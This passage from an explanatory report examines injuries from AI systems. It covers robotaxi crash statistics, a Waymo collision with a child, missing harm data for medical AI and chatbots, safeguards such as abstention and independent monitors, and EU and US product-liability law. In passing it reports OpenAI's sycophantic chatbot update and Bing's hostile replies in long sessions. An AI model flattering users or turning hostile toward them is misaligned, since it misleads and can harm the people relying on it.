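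Each death raises the upper limit. With two deaths, for example, it would be about 6.3 divided by the number of miles, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The best estimate would be 0.7, well below the human average, but the true rate could still be almost twice that average. The national figure is also a poor standard for robotaxis because it includes rural highways, where robotaxis don't drive.

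Less severe outcomes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. Against that rate, only 14 million miles without such a crash would suggest a lower rate. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true average could be as high as about 9 for that distance, which would still be 85% below the human rate.

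### Waymo against human drivers

Several analyses have compared Waymo's cars with people:

| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes people would normally report to police | 68% lower |
| IIHS | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower |
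| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% lower |

The insurance comparison comes from work Waymo did with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this work also compared Waymo's cars with only recent models that have modern driver assistance. Bodily-injury claims were still 90% lower for Waymo's cars, so the age of other people's cars can't explain much of the difference.

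The IIHS result is especially useful because IIHS had no product to defend. But it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Waymo chose its own methods, though it publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can check its counts.

Unreported human crashes are the most obvious source of bias. Robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about crashes as trivial as a scraped undercarriage, whereas about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS result, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

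Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely.

Waymo deals with the same problem by raising the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

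The type of road could matter more. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). Neither result measures how safe the cars are on freeways, where they later drove into closed construction zones. Analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

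Even within a city, some streets are much more dangerous than others. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, since a robotaxi spends more time in busy districts than an average car does, but it makes the result depend on Waymo's estimate of how risk varies across the city. The two analyses agree fairly well in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco:

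| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

IIHS had little data from Austin, so its figure there is unreliable. The gap between the two analyses in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. They cover different periods, and Waymo's cars may have improved over time. They also count different outcomes, and the cars may have many minor crashes there but few injuries. The choice of benchmark could explain part of the gap too, since the human-driver injury rate Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix. Applying the benchmarks from both analyses to the same crashes would show how much.

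Injury counts can also make a robotaxi that often drives empty look safer than it is, because there are fewer passengers to injure. Empty seats have less effect on injuries to people outside the car. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so empty seats are unlikely to account for most of the overall reduction.

All of these comparisons use an average of human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That average is a sensible standard for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend is probably comparing the robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver, which is a stricter standard.

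### Why Tesla has no comparable figure

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. By early 2026, the news site Electrek had counted 14 crashes in NHTSA's data and estimated that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles. That is about one crash every 57,000 miles, which seems much worse than the rate for human drivers.

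But if only 22% of those crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS sample, there would be about 3, or roughly 4 per million miles. That is close to the human rate in the IIHS study. The real share could be higher, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some of the smallest bumps. Tesla had also withheld the crash descriptions that researchers would need to sort the crashes.

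There were so few crashes that even a correct count would be consistent with a wide range of crash rates. A Tesla employee also rode in the cars for most of those miles, ready to intervene. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would do alone, and it can't show whether they are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

### The child in Santa Monica

An average can't show whether a car drove carefully enough in a particular place. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica within two blocks of an elementary school during morning drop-off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

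Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Its computer model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so the car hit with less than a fifth of the energy:

$$\left(\frac{6}{14}\right)^2 \approx 0.18$$

If the model is right, the car's faster reaction probably spared the child a worse injury. But Waymo compared the car with a human driver in the same situation, presumably approaching at the same 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down.

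A rough calculation shows how much a lower approach speed could matter. Suppose the Waymo began braking half a second after the child appeared, and both it and the modelled human could slow at 7 m/s². The speeds Waymo gave then imply that the child appeared about 7.4 metres ahead and that the modelled human started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. A person who reacted as slowly as the modelled human but approached at 13 mph would have stopped just short of the child.

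The half-second is an assumption, so the 13 mph threshold is approximate. Still, a fairly small reduction in approach speed could have made up for a human's slower reaction. The Waymo reacted faster, so it would have needed an even smaller reduction to avoid the collision. Its 17 mph was below the usual 25 mph limit near California schools, but a legal speed can still be too fast when parked cars hide the pavement.

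NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January into whether the car had driven with appropriate caution. It planned to examine how Waymo's software is designed to drive near schools, whether the cars keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Opening an evaluation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The NTSB began its own investigation and had not determined a cause when it issued its preliminary account.

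Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't answer NHTSA's question, because a fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would and still drive too fast past schools. A small software change might prevent several of the remaining injuries there.

### Fewer injuries, but to different people

A new technology can reduce the total number of injuries without reducing every kind equally. Waymo's figures for injury crashes over 271.3 million miles show this clearly:

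| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 |

Every type of crash listed is less common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, but rear-end crashes fall by only about half. They make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. People hurt in crashes with a Waymo are therefore more likely to have been in a rear-end crash, and less likely to be pedestrians, than people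 hurt in crashes with human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this mix of crash types to study companies that don't publish their mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than total crashes, its share must also fall. But a change in share doesn't show whether a fleet has become safer, because the share of rear-end crashes can rise whether the fleet becomes safer or more dangerous. The method can show where a company's cars have unusual problems, but not how often they crash.

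Driverless cars can also cause injuries that human drivers almost never do. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian to the kerb because it had mistaken a frontal collision for a scrape, which few human drivers would do. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance, and robotaxis would injure 15 in familiar ways and 5 in new ones over the same distance. The total falls by 80%, but 5 people suffer injuries that a human driver probably wouldn't have caused. Those 5 people can be identified and may sue, while nobody can tell who avoided injury, which can make the technology look worse than it is. But the 5 injuries still matter, and the lower total doesn't excuse a defect that the company could have fixed.

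Some new injuries may not appear in the comparison. Waymo includes only crashes in which another road user or object touched its car, because police data on human drivers are limited in much the same way. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and a motorcyclist falls while swerving around it, the injury would not count. The death of a patient who died after a stopped robotaxi delayed the ambulance would not count either.

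An average over past miles also reflects how earlier versions of the software drove. Waymo's 2025 update, which made its cars pass stopped school buses, affected the whole fleet within weeks, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A company with an excellent record over hundreds of millions of miles could therefore release a version that is worse in some situations, and the average would not change noticeably until much later.

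### Figures missing for medical AI and chatbots

No one has published a comparison like Waymo's for most medical AI. Researchers can't calculate an injury rate from the FDA's reports, as the TruDi case showed. For a surgical navigation system, they would need to know how many operations used the AI features, how many of those patients had complications, and how often similar patients had the same complications in operations without those features.

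Detecting an increase in a rare complication requires data on many operations. Suppose a serious complication normally occurs in 1 operation in 1,000, and a faulty tool doubles the rate. A study would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy hospital might never do that many, but researchers could detect the increase using a national register that recorded the software version.

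Chatbot companies know how many people use their products and how much. Outsiders don't know how many users were injured or how many would have become ill without using a chatbot, and OpenAI's estimates of distressed users don't provide either number. Jiao and colleagues note that there is no mandatory channel for reporting AI incidents involving children, so the known cases come mainly from journalists, lawsuits and campaigners.

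Randomised trials provide a proper comparison, but most are too small to detect rare injuries. If 1,000 people used a chatbot in a trial and none suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. For a product with 800 million users, that would be up to 2.4 million people injured. The same trial result would also be consistent with only a few hundred injuries.

Expert opinion is one substitute for missing measurements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts rate anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. The 272 participants rated 24 AI risks, including a lack of capability or robustness. On average, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies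 and governments took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Those numbers, though alarming, have little bearing on how often AI injures people today. A financial collapse could meet the definition even if it injured no one, and thousands of separate injuries would fall far short of it. Saeri and colleagues write that the percentages express what experts believe, not how often such events occur. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no demonstrated record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

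The ratings could still help decide which risks to study first, but the ranking depends on which question the experts answered. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers many of the cases in which people trusted a wrong answer, ranked 8th when the experts chose their top concerns and 20th when they rated severity.

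## What reduces the risk, and who answers for the injury

A developer can reduce the risk of injury at each step of the causal chain by avoiding triggering conditions, making errors rarer, catching more of them, or making the remaining ones less harmful. Organisations do all of these things but seldom measure how many injuries these measures prevent. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found that 6,893 described some action in response. About 40% of the labels given to these actions were missing from an earlier classification based on published safety frameworks. The new categories include restricting a feature, taking legal action and denying the problem. These categories describe what organisations do after a failure, which may differ from what works.

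### Avoiding conditions the system cannot handle

Restricting where and when a system operates reduces the number of conditions that can trigger a failure. Waymo, for example, limits driving where floods are likely, and Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, works only on mapped highways. Such a restriction doesn't require a better model, so a company can often impose it the same day it learns of a danger.

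Restricting where a driving system can operate can't protect people from dangers in the places where it is allowed. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a San Antonio highway where Ford allowed the system to operate, killing the stationary car's driver.

Restrictions can also move the risk elsewhere. If robotaxis stop running in heavy rain, some of their passengers will drive themselves through the same rain. A restriction reduces total injuries only if what people do instead is safer.

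### Finding errors before release

Developers can test a system on rare, dangerous situations. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated 72 fatal crashes from in and around Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made a further 10% less severe.

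The company produced these results in its own simulator, using crashes that human drivers had caused. Such crashes include few of the mistakes that only software makes, such as driving on because it misjudges that a stopped school bus needs more room.

A company can limit the damage from such mistakes by releasing an update to a small part of its fleet first. If only a tenth of Waymo's cars had run the release with the school-bus defect for two weeks, they would have driven about 400,000 miles. That would have kept the defect out of the other 90%, but at the citation rate given earlier, the chance of at least one citation would have been only about 25%.

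If the cars had also logged every illegal pass, and these were ten times as common as citations, the chance of recording at least one would have been about 94%. A staged release therefore works much better if the company looks for hazards itself instead of waiting for complaints. The company also has to look for the right hazards. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic update on a small group of users, but mainly measured whether they liked it.

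### Sending doubtful cases to people

A system can also abstain, withholding its answer when its confidence is low and passing the case to a person. Suppose a system gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and the developer sends the 10% with the lowest confidence to reviewers. If the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, those 1,000 cases might contain 140 of the errors. If the reviewers catch them all, 60 errors remain in the other 9,000 cases, and the error rate among automatic answers falls from 2% to 0.67%. Reviewing a random 10% would have removed only about 20 errors.

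Distribution shift can undo this. Suppose the system moves to a new hospital, where it makes 500 errors and is as confident in most of them as in its correct answers:

| | Familiar cases | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 200 | 500 |
| Errors among the 1,000 least confident | 140 | 100 |
| Errors left in the other 9,000 | 60 | 400 |
| Error rate among automatic answers | 0.67% | 4.4% |

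The reviewers are as busy as before and still correct every error they see, so they have no reason to suspect a problem. The hospital could detect it by also having them check a random sample of the confident answers. A sample of 200 would typically contain one or two errors before the shift and about nine after it.

In 2020, Amita Kamath and colleagues tested a question-answering model that could abstain on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. When abstention was based on the model's own confidence, it could answer 48% of the questions while getting 80% of those answers right. When abstention was based on a separate model trained to predict its errors, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy.

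In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a mammogram and when to defer to clinicians. On past UK screening records, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. No patient's care depended on those decisions, so the result still needs confirmation in a clinic.

Chatbots can also decline to answer. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, compared two OpenAI models on questions about obscure facts. One answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while the other declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. The first model answered 24% correctly and the second 22%, so the first model's extra answers were almost all wrong.

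Real reviewers miss some errors, especially when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This favours abstention over having people check everything, because errors make up 14% of the cases sent to reviewers in the example but only 2% of all cases. If the reviewers missed 16% of the errors sent to them, about 22 would get through, bringing the total to 82 with the errors in cases that weren't sent for review.

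### Adding a second system that fails differently

An independent monitor, such as a separate braking system, can catch errors faster than a person can. How much it helps depends on how often both systems fail at the same time:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses given that the first misses})$$

Suppose the main system misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.1%. But if fog causes most of the misses and both systems rely on cameras, the monitor might miss 80% of the obstacles that the main system misses. Together they would then miss 0.8%, hardly better than the main system alone.

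The best evidence comes from automatic emergency braking, which monitors a human driver. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with this feature and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as similar cars without them. In 2022, she found that versions that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but she found no reduction on unlit roads in the dark, where human drivers also have the most trouble seeing.

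### Making the remaining errors less harmful

Driving more slowly makes a collision less likely to kill. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2013 that a pedestrian's average risk of death was 10% when struck at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. His data came from US crashes in the 1990s, and the taller vehicles now common may be more dangerous at the same speeds.

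Robot makers can limit force in a similar way. A 2016 ISO specification for robots that work beside people sets a maximum force for each part of the body, such as 65 newtons for pressing on the face and 140 for the hand. These limits protect even a worker the robot doesn't detect. They don't make a robot holding a blade safe, and they make robots too slow or weak for some jobs.

Getting help quickly after an injury can make it less severe. Since 2018, the EU has required new car models to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash. A 2006 Finnish study estimated that this technology could prevent 4% to 8% of road deaths, mostly because help would arrive sooner.

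### What chatbot safeguards achieve

Most figures on chatbot safeguards come from developers and measure the chatbot's replies. OpenAI, for example, measured its reported improvements in conversations about suicide by how often replies met the company's own standard. These figures don't show how many users sought help or felt better.

In 2019, before the current chatbots, Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues published an independent trial on Koko, an online peer-support service that used machine learning to identify users in crisis. Some of these users received a list of crisis services. Others also went through a short exchange about their reasons for not contacting one, and they were 23% more likely to report later that they had used a crisis service. The result is based only on users who answered the follow-up questions, but it suggests that a chatbot should do more than display a phone number.

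Independent tests show that chatbots still have difficulty recognising when a user needs help. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues put each of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had ranked by risk, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never gave a direct answer to the highest-risk questions, but none of the three chatbots reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk. The test used single questions, so it doesn't show how the chatbots respond after hours of conversation.

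Safeguards for children depend on first working out who is a child. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and within days the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. OpenAI has since begun to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Adults wrongly classed as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Photo-based age checks also make errors. In a 2024 NIST test, even a leading algorithm misjudged people's ages by about three years on average, enough to let many 16-year-olds pass as adults.

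Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The ban removes the hazard for the minors the company correctly identifies. It may also upset young users who are attached to a character, and no published study compares their mental health before and after the change.

Limiting session length could plausibly reduce the risk, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In February 2023, Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation after long sessions had produced strange and hostile replies. Microsoft reported that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages, so a limit of 50 would affect few users, but probably many of those most at risk.

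In the earlier example, harmful replies become more frequent halfway through a 1,000-turn conversation. Splitting those turns into 20 fresh conversations would keep the rate of harmful replies at 0.1% and reduce the chance of at least one from 99.6% to 63%. Because the benefit comes from starting fresh, a memory feature that carries the old conversation into the new one could remove that benefit. To reduce the risk further, the limit would have to make people talk to the chatbot less, and it should not cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

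### How failures become known

Regulators can require a fix only if they learn about a failure. Companies have to report some failures, but the rules differ in what they cover:

| Rule | What companies must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Crashes involving automated driving, and the more serious ones involving driver assistance | 5 days for serious crashes |
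| FDA device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days for manufacturers |
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health and certain other harms involving high-risk systems | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm to health |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |

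NHTSA's order covers crashes, so it doesn't apply when a robotaxi drives past children leaving a school bus without hitting any of them. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. A carmaker may never learn of a crash involving its driver-assistance system unless the car transmits data, so companies with better-connected cars look worse.

The FDA's rules are broader in that they cover dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. But, as in the TruDi case, the reports don't state how many times a device was used. The rules also apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover a general chatbot that gives medical advice. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and a doctor may not realise that software contributed to a patient's injury.

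Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. The duty to report serious incidents also covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duty will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

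Even after those dates, the Act won't cover many of the injuries described so far. Cars fall mostly outside it because they have their own approval laws, and companies report injuries from medical devices under separate EU rules. Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, though the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission.

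California's law defines critical safety incidents as events such as the theft of a model, a loss of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify.

Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures such as outages, which software can detect much more easily than a user's slow psychological decline.

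### The EU's new liability rules

A new EU directive will make manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and their developers as manufacturers. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

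The directive covers psychological injury only if it is medically recognised. Its introduction describes this as certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Someone whose chatbot worsened a diagnosed psychosis could therefore qualify, but someone who grieved for a discontinued companion without becoming ill probably could not. The directive doesn't cover privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves.

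Several of the rules address problems from earlier cases. According to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal monitoring service, a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It also can't exclude liability through its terms of use. A court may reduce compensation because the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party was. A patient injured because a doctor followed a defective program's advice can therefore still claim in full from the manufacturer. A bystander such as Naibel Benavides Leon could also claim in full under these rules, whereas the Florida jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the harm.

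Proving a defect in a learned model could be very expensive, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that a court may also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

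Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. A company might try this defence for a model's unexpected behaviour, but it would be weak for sycophancy or invented facts, which researchers have described for years.

It is harder to say whether the directive covers wrong answers from chatbots, because it treats software as a product but not information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. An injured user could reply that the software produced the answer and that its design made such errors likely.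 No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 law, so if a chatbot changes every few weeks, courts may have to decide whether an update modified it enough to make it a new product.

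Each country also has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that three of the 27 countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order suppliers and regulators, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. On 4 December, Ireland had not yet published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

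The delay matters because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law includes it. A court can interpret existing law in line with the directive, but only as far as that law's wording allows. Once in place, the national laws will still differ slightly. Freeman and colleagues note that the Dutch draft doesn't mention medical recognition of psychological harm and that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law.

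The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers. The European Commission proposed a second law to help people sue those at fault, such as a company that used an AI system carelessly, but then withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring them back.

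The UK is considering a similar change to its product liability law. The Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products and expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American product liability comes mostly from state law. Its best-known ruling on information dates from 1991. Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and a federal appeals court in California ruled that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and said that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. William Hickman's plant-identification app resembles both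 the book and the charts.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, reports that the court rejected the company's argument that its chatbot was a service. The claims could proceed because they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed.

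Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and only in deciding whether the case could continue. The parties then settled. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot's words are a product, and it doesn't bind the California court hearing the Raine case and similar suits against OpenAI.

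In those suits, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". It also told a federal court in Florida in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, users could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company was careless.

The distinction between design and words is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design feature. Sycophancy comes from how a company trains a model, but users experience it only through the model's words. A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI may test the distinction. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

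The pastor alleges a physical injury, but people whose injuries are purely psychological may face another obstacle in some states. According to Mondaq, a federal court dismissed claims of online gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. The same harm could qualify for compensation in the EU if a doctor had diagnosed it.

State attorneys general can avoid both obstacles by suing over what a company told its customers. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, nine days after eight other states filed suits. These cases don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, but the penalties usually go to the state rather than to injured users.

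Some states have also passed laws regulating companies that offer chatbots. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Only the state can enforce it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for known minors to take a break. It also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives users a claim that doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

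Another California law, AB 316, took effect the same month. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove that the system caused the injury, which is usually the hardest part of a claim over psychological harm.
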